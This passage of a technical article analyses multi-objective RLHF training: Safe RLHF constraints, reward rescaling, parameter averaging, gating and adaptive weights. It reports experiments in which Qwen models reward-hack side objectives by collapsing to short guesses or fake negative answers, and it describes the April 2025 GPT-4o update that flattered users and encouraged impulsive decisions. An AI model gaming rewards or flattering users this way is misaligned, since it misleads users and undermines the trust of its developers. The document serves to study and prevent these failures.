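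Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still write harmful responses. If developers require an average harmlessness of 0.45 in the example above, the best policy writes the (1, 0) response 55% of the time and the (0, 1) response 45% of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the compromise, but more than half of its responses have a harmlessness of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of limit an "expected safety constraint" and counts a single response as safe only if its own cost is zero or less. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. A developer could prevent the safe responses from offsetting the dangerous one by averaging only the positive part of each cost, which would raise the average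 to 0.8.

The multiplier can also make training unstable. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which proposes a competing method, describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF. In the example, instability can arise when only the first two responses are available and there is no KL penalty. The policy moves towards the helpful response whenever λ is below 1. Harmlessness then drops, λ rises above 1, and the policy switches to the harmless response. With a KL penalty of 0.1, training can settle at λ ≈ 0.98, where the policy writes the helpful response 55% of the time. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies how to make the final policy settle when there is one main objective and a required minimum for each of the others.

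Even a stable run may end above the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting the constraint, and proposes a version that meets it with a stated probability. But such a guarantee applies to the learned cost, and the cost model of Dai and colleagues gave 14% of test responses a cost with the wrong sign. An early result in *BeaverTails* (2023) has a similar weakness, because the drop in cost after constrained training of a small language model was measured with the same cost model used in training.

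Developers can also change the trade-off between reward and cost without training the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances the two while the model generates its response.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) uses constraints to prevent overoptimisation. Each reward model is a useful guide only up to a certain score, so the method trains the policy to reach that score but not exceed it. Each constraint has a multiplier, which serves as the reward model's weight and changes during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the right score for one reward model. Developers train a policy without a KL penalty, plot its score against the score from a trusted "gold" reward model, and note the score at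 which the gold score peaks. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying close to the starting model.

In that later implementation, the function that kept the original multipliers between −1 and 1 made them adjust too slowly. They stayed high long after the policy had met its target, so the team clipped them to the same range instead. The more serious problem is that finding the peak requires a trustworthy measure of quality. Moskovitz et al. also propose a way to search for the right scores during a single run, but that search needs such a measure too.

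### Rescaling scores and averaging policies

If helpfulness runs from 0 to 100 and harmlessness from 0 to 1, equal weights almost ignore harmlessness. Some methods avoid this by rescaling each objective within the group of responses to a prompt. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give the formula for one of them, MO-GRPO:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the score of response $i$ on objective $k$, and $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores on that objective.

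Rescaling makes the units irrelevant, but it also gives rare successes a large influence, because an objective that only one response meets has a small standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are correct but long, and one of the other four is brief. After rescaling, correct responses get +1 for correctness and wrong ones get −1, while the brief response gets +2.65 for brevity and the rest get −0.38. The brief wrong response gets a total of 1.65 and each correct response gets 0.62, although a plain sum of the original scores would have rated them equally.

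A developer can also train a separate policy on each objective and average the policies' parameters, as in *Rewarded soups* (2023). For two policies with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the combined policy has parameters $w\theta_1 + (1-w)\theta_2$. The developer can try many values of $w$ without more training. *Rewarded soups* reports that this efficiently produces Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other available policy is better on one objective without being worse on another.

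Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, however. A policy that always gives a very short wrong answer can meet it, because no policy gives shorter answers. Nothing restrains a policy trained on a single side objective, either. Li and colleagues mention that a policy trained only on brevity may write nine-token answers, and averaging its parameters with those of a policy trained on correctness could carry over some of that tendency.

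### Why the easier objective wins

Li and colleagues use a small model to explain how a policy can abandon an objective that training explicitly rewards. The policy chooses among three actions: an easy one, such as guessing a short answer; a wanted one, such as working out the solution; and one that earns nothing. The main reward is 1 for a correct response, and the side reward is 1 for a brief one.

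Two numbers describe the task. Compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that the wanted action earns the main reward when it does not earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Easy action | Wanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 10% | 10% |
| Correct only | 0% | 81% |
| Brief only | 90% | 0% |
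| Neither | 0% | 9% |

The easy action is always brief and is correct 10% of the time, so its equal-weight average is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. The wanted action is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, so its average is (0.91 + 0.1)/2 = 0.505. Training on this average favours the easy action because it is certain to be brief, while the wanted action is not certain to be correct. But if the developer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the easy action is worth only 0.19 and the wanted one 0.83.

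More generally, let $f(1,0)$ be the combined reward for a response that is correct but not brief, and $f(0,0)$ the reward for one that is neither. For a rule that treats the two rewards alike, the easy action's advantage is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 in the example. It disappears only if the wanted action never fails or every response earns both rewards.

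They prove that GRPO then makes the probability of the easy action approach 1 from any starting policy. This holds for any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, never lowers the total when one of them rises, and gives a higher total for one success than for none. The proof requires both η and ρ to be below 1. It also assumes a single prompt, rewards of 0 or 1, no KL penalty, and a policy that follows the expected update at every step rather than updates from random samples. The result extends to Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, but not to MO-GRPO, which in their calculations sometimes keeps the wanted action.

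The drift can take a long time to appear. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of the wanted action and a 5% chance of the easy one. At first the wanted action becomes more likely, and the true reward rises with it. Later the easy action becomes more likely instead, and its probability reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates.

A KL penalty could prevent this in the small model. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.045 multiplies the odds of the easy action over the wanted one by only $e^{0.45}$, about 1.6, so the wanted action would remain far more likely. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 90, and the easy action would end up ten times as likely as the wanted one. The theorem's result is therefore a concern when training is long and the penalty is weak.

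Whether the result is a failure also depends on what the developer values. Someone who cared equally about correctness and brevity should prefer the easy action. Li and colleagues call the outcome multi-reward hacking only when another policy scores higher under the true reward. This requires $\rho w_P > w_A$, where $w_P$ and $w_A$ are the true weights for the main reward and the side reward. Part of the problem is that equal weights are easy to write down, even for developers who do not value the objectives equally.

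### What happened to language models

Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on difficult maths problems with a main reward for a correct final answer. One side reward went to answers under 200 tokens, which a developer might plausibly want. Another went to negative final answers, which imitates a fault in a grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, where pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct:

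| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward | Share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal-weight average | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76% |
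| Constraint on the side reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 92% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

A nine-token answer has room for little more than the word "Answer" and a guess. A developer would see the damage only by comparing the equal-weight policy with one trained on correctness alone. Compared with the starting model, the equal-weight policy almost tripled pass@4. The starting model seems to have scored so low partly because its answers often hit the 512-token limit before they were finished.

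The minimum failed even though it gave no reward for a brief wrong answer. It gave none for a long correct answer either, so the policy had little incentive to learn to reason. The easiest way to be both brief and correct was a lucky guess. With the minimum, 20.5% of answers were both, compared with 33.2% with gating, so the minimum did worse even at producing the answers it was designed to reward.

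The test of constraints was narrow. It required at least half of the answers to be brief and set no requirement for correctness. Once more than half were brief, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the policy never recovered. By the end, its success rate was only slightly higher with four attempts (0.222) than with one (0.206), so it was probably repeating the same guess. When all the answers in a group are the same, they earn the same reward and provide no training signal for GRPO. Li and colleagues did not test maximising brevity subject to a minimum for correctness, which would be closer to what developers want.

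The same failure occurred in programming. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.593 when trained on correctness alone. Adding a reward for programs that ran within 60 milliseconds lowered this to 0.350 under the equal-weight average. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, the policy wrote programs that stopped immediately, and pass@4 fell to 0.108.

Larger models were also affected. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, trained with the negative-answer reward, was as accurate as the correctness-only policy for most of the run. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the correctness-only policy. A developer who ended the run early would have concluded that the two rewards worked well together.

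A KL penalty of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse in the Qwen experiments, and a penalty of 1 left the policy hardly better than the starting model. Li and colleagues tested no values in between.

### Why a small weight may not be enough

Giving brevity a weight of 0.1 does not solve the problem on hard prompts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Take a prompt with eight responses, with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. If four are correct and long, two are brief and wrong, and two are neither, the brief wrong answers get an advantage of −0.88, and training discourages them. Now suppose the problem is so hard that none of the eight is correct. The two brief answers score 0.1 and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.043, so each brief answer gets

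$$\frac{0.1 - 0.025}{0.043} \approx 1.73$$

Reducing the weight to 0.001 would make both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage 100 times smaller, so the advantage would still be 1.73. If each response to a prompt has a 10% chance of being correct, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct response. What the policy learns from these groups can also affect its responses to easier prompts, because the same network responds to both hard and easy prompts.

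In Li and colleagues' calculations with incompatible rewards (η = 0), any side weight smaller than the main weight was safe when the wanted action succeeded at least 75% of the time. When it succeeded 20% of the time or less, training selected the easy action at every side weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the main weight. Dr.GRPO preserves the size of the weights, so in the small model it selects the wanted action whenever the ratio of the side weight to the main weight is below ρ. But if some prompts are almost impossible, no positive side weight is safe for every prompt.

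The experiments gave less clear-cut results than the calculations. With the negative-answer reward, a weight of 0.1 was safe for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, training with any side weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended in almost 100% negative answers, and lower weights only delayed this. Developers therefore cannot assume that a weight tuned on one model will be safe for another.

### Gating, and choosing what to trust

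Gating pays for a side objective only when the response meets the main one. With a main reward $R_P$ and a side reward $R_A$, Li and colleagues use

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ sets the size of the bonus and is not a Lagrange multiplier. At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is brief, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a brief correct answer earns 1. In the small model the easy action now averages 0.1 and the wanted one 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that training then converges on the wanted action from any starting policy, provided ρ is above zero and η is below 1.

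Rewarding brevity still lowered performance. Qwen3-4B's answers were 44% shorter with gating than with correctness alone, but its pass@4 was 0.581 instead of 0.634. Two Llama models lost more, with the share of correct answers falling from 76.6% to 65.7% and 62.7%. The size of the bonus mattered little for Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ rose from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone.

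Developers must decide which objective to use as the gate, or anchor. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training a copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps. They measure each copy's per-token KL divergence from the starting model and choose the reward that produced the smallest divergence. They reason that shortcuts are rare in the starting model's responses, so a copy that adopts one has to diverge far from that model. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 with the brevity reward and 1.01 with the correctness reward. The method selected correctness in all their experiments.

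A reward is not trustworthy just because it moves the policy very little, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A reward that every response already earns would not move the policy at all, so this test would select it as the anchor, and the gate would always be open. Developers usually know that correctness matters more than brevity, so naming the anchor themselves takes less work and is safer. The test is more useful as a warning, because a reward that moves the policy unusually far should be examined more closely.

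Gating also needs an anchor with a meaningful zero. If an ordinary reward model scored a bad answer −2, the formula at λ = 1 would give −1 if the answer was long and −2 if it was brief, penalising brevity. A developer could instead use a pass-or-fail check, such as whether a response's cost in Safe RLHF is below zero, but a mistake in that check would wrongly grant or withhold all the other rewards.

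The experiments used artificial side rewards and a main reward that a program could verify. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes a single main objective. It does not cover cases where two objectives matter equally, such as helpfulness and harmlessness in a medical answer.

### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues described the same failure a month earlier and proposed a different solution. Their method, AMRP, gives more weight to an objective if its average is below the others', if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 and format and length each average 0.9. With AMRP's default settings, accuracy's low average alone would give it about nine times the weight of format or length.

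They tested Qwen3-4B on three sets of maths problems. The overall figure in the table is the average of accuracy, format and length:

| Training | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.9 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 75.4 |
| Weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 80.1 |
| AMRP, starting from equal weights | 60.7 | 66.8 |

Both fixed-weight policies have a higher overall average than AMRP, although they became worse at maths than the starting model. Choosing a policy by this average would repeat the mistake made in training, which was to let gains on other objectives outweigh the loss in maths.

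Accuracy also depended on the training algorithm. With equal weights, it was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO, which rescales each reward separately, and 54.3 under PPO. Rescaling helped here, but MO-GRPO, a similar method, collapsed in Li and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different tasks and side rewards, so the results do not show which method is better in general.

AMRP made much less difference when the rewards came from a learned model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The overall score was 79.5 with AMRP and 78.9 with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that these scores mostly rose together, which left little imbalance to correct. The same reward model also judged the finished policies, so the test could not detect any errors in its scores that training had exploited.

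At the start of training, only 0.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers were negative, so AMRP would classify a faulty side reward for negative answers as lagging and increase its weight. Gating would apply that reward only when the answer was correct. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP does not check whether a reward is valid, so it suits developers who trust all their rewards, while gating suits those who trust one much more than the rest.

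### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to the company's mix of rewards.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It had also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or an experiment that separated the causes.

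A modest change in weights could have such an effect without anyone deciding to reward flattery more than honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores a frank answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and the user ratings score the flattering answer 1.0 higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.12. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. If β is 0.1, this change in weights lowers the odds of a frank answer over a flattering one from 3.3 times their starting value to 0.67 times.

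OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

That user trial was weak evidence because it shared a signal with training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people would do well in such a trial. The expert testers were a more independent check, though they had not been asked to look for sycophancy specifically.

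The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

GPT-4o's sycophancy resembles the maths experiments in that an easily earned reward competed with a harder one, but the evidence that this caused the sycophancy is much weaker. A more convincing test would have been to repeat the training without the user ratings, then without each of the other changes in turn, and measure sycophancy each time. ChatGPT's later goblin habit had a simpler explanation, since OpenAI traced it to a single reward signal.

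### What to log for each objective

Developers should record each objective's average before applying weights, and plot the main objective on its own. But averages don't show whether the same responses succeed on several objectives. If 28% of answers are correct and 55% are brief, the share that are both could be anything from 0% to 28%.

Counting the combinations settles this. The following shares for Qwen3-1.7B come from Li and colleagues' results, with some worked out by subtraction:

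| Training reward | Correct and brief | Correct only | Brief only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 4.3% | 26.7% | 7.1% | 61.9% |
| Equal-weight average | 11.9% | 0% | 88.1% | 0% |
| Gating | 16.4% | 11.8% | 38.6% | 33.2% |

The "brief only" column shows the collapse under the equal-weight average. It also shows that gating left many brief wrong answers, which overall accuracy would not reveal. Yuan and colleagues track a similar figure, the share of responses that are wrong but earn both the format and length rewards. With learned scores, developers can set a passing mark for each objective and count responses the same way. With many objectives, there are too many combinations to plot, so it makes sense to track the share of responses that fail the main objective but pass most of the others.

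An objective's actual influence on training is also worth logging, because its weight alone does not determine it. A rough measure is the weight multiplied by the standard deviation of that objective's scores within a group. If four of the eight responses in a group are correct and two are brief, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.45 for correctness and 0.043 for brevity, so brevity has about 9% of the influence. If none of the eight is correct, brevity has all of it. Developers should plot each objective's influence separately for easy and hard prompts, along with the share of groups in which no response succeeds on the main objective.

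If the weights or multipliers change during training, developers should log their values too. A multiplier that keeps rising suggests that the policy cannot meet the corresponding constraint, and one that swings up and down suggests that training is alternating between objectives. Finally, developers should save a sample of full responses with all their scores, because a sudden rise in one objective's score is much easier to explain when someone can read the responses that scored highly.
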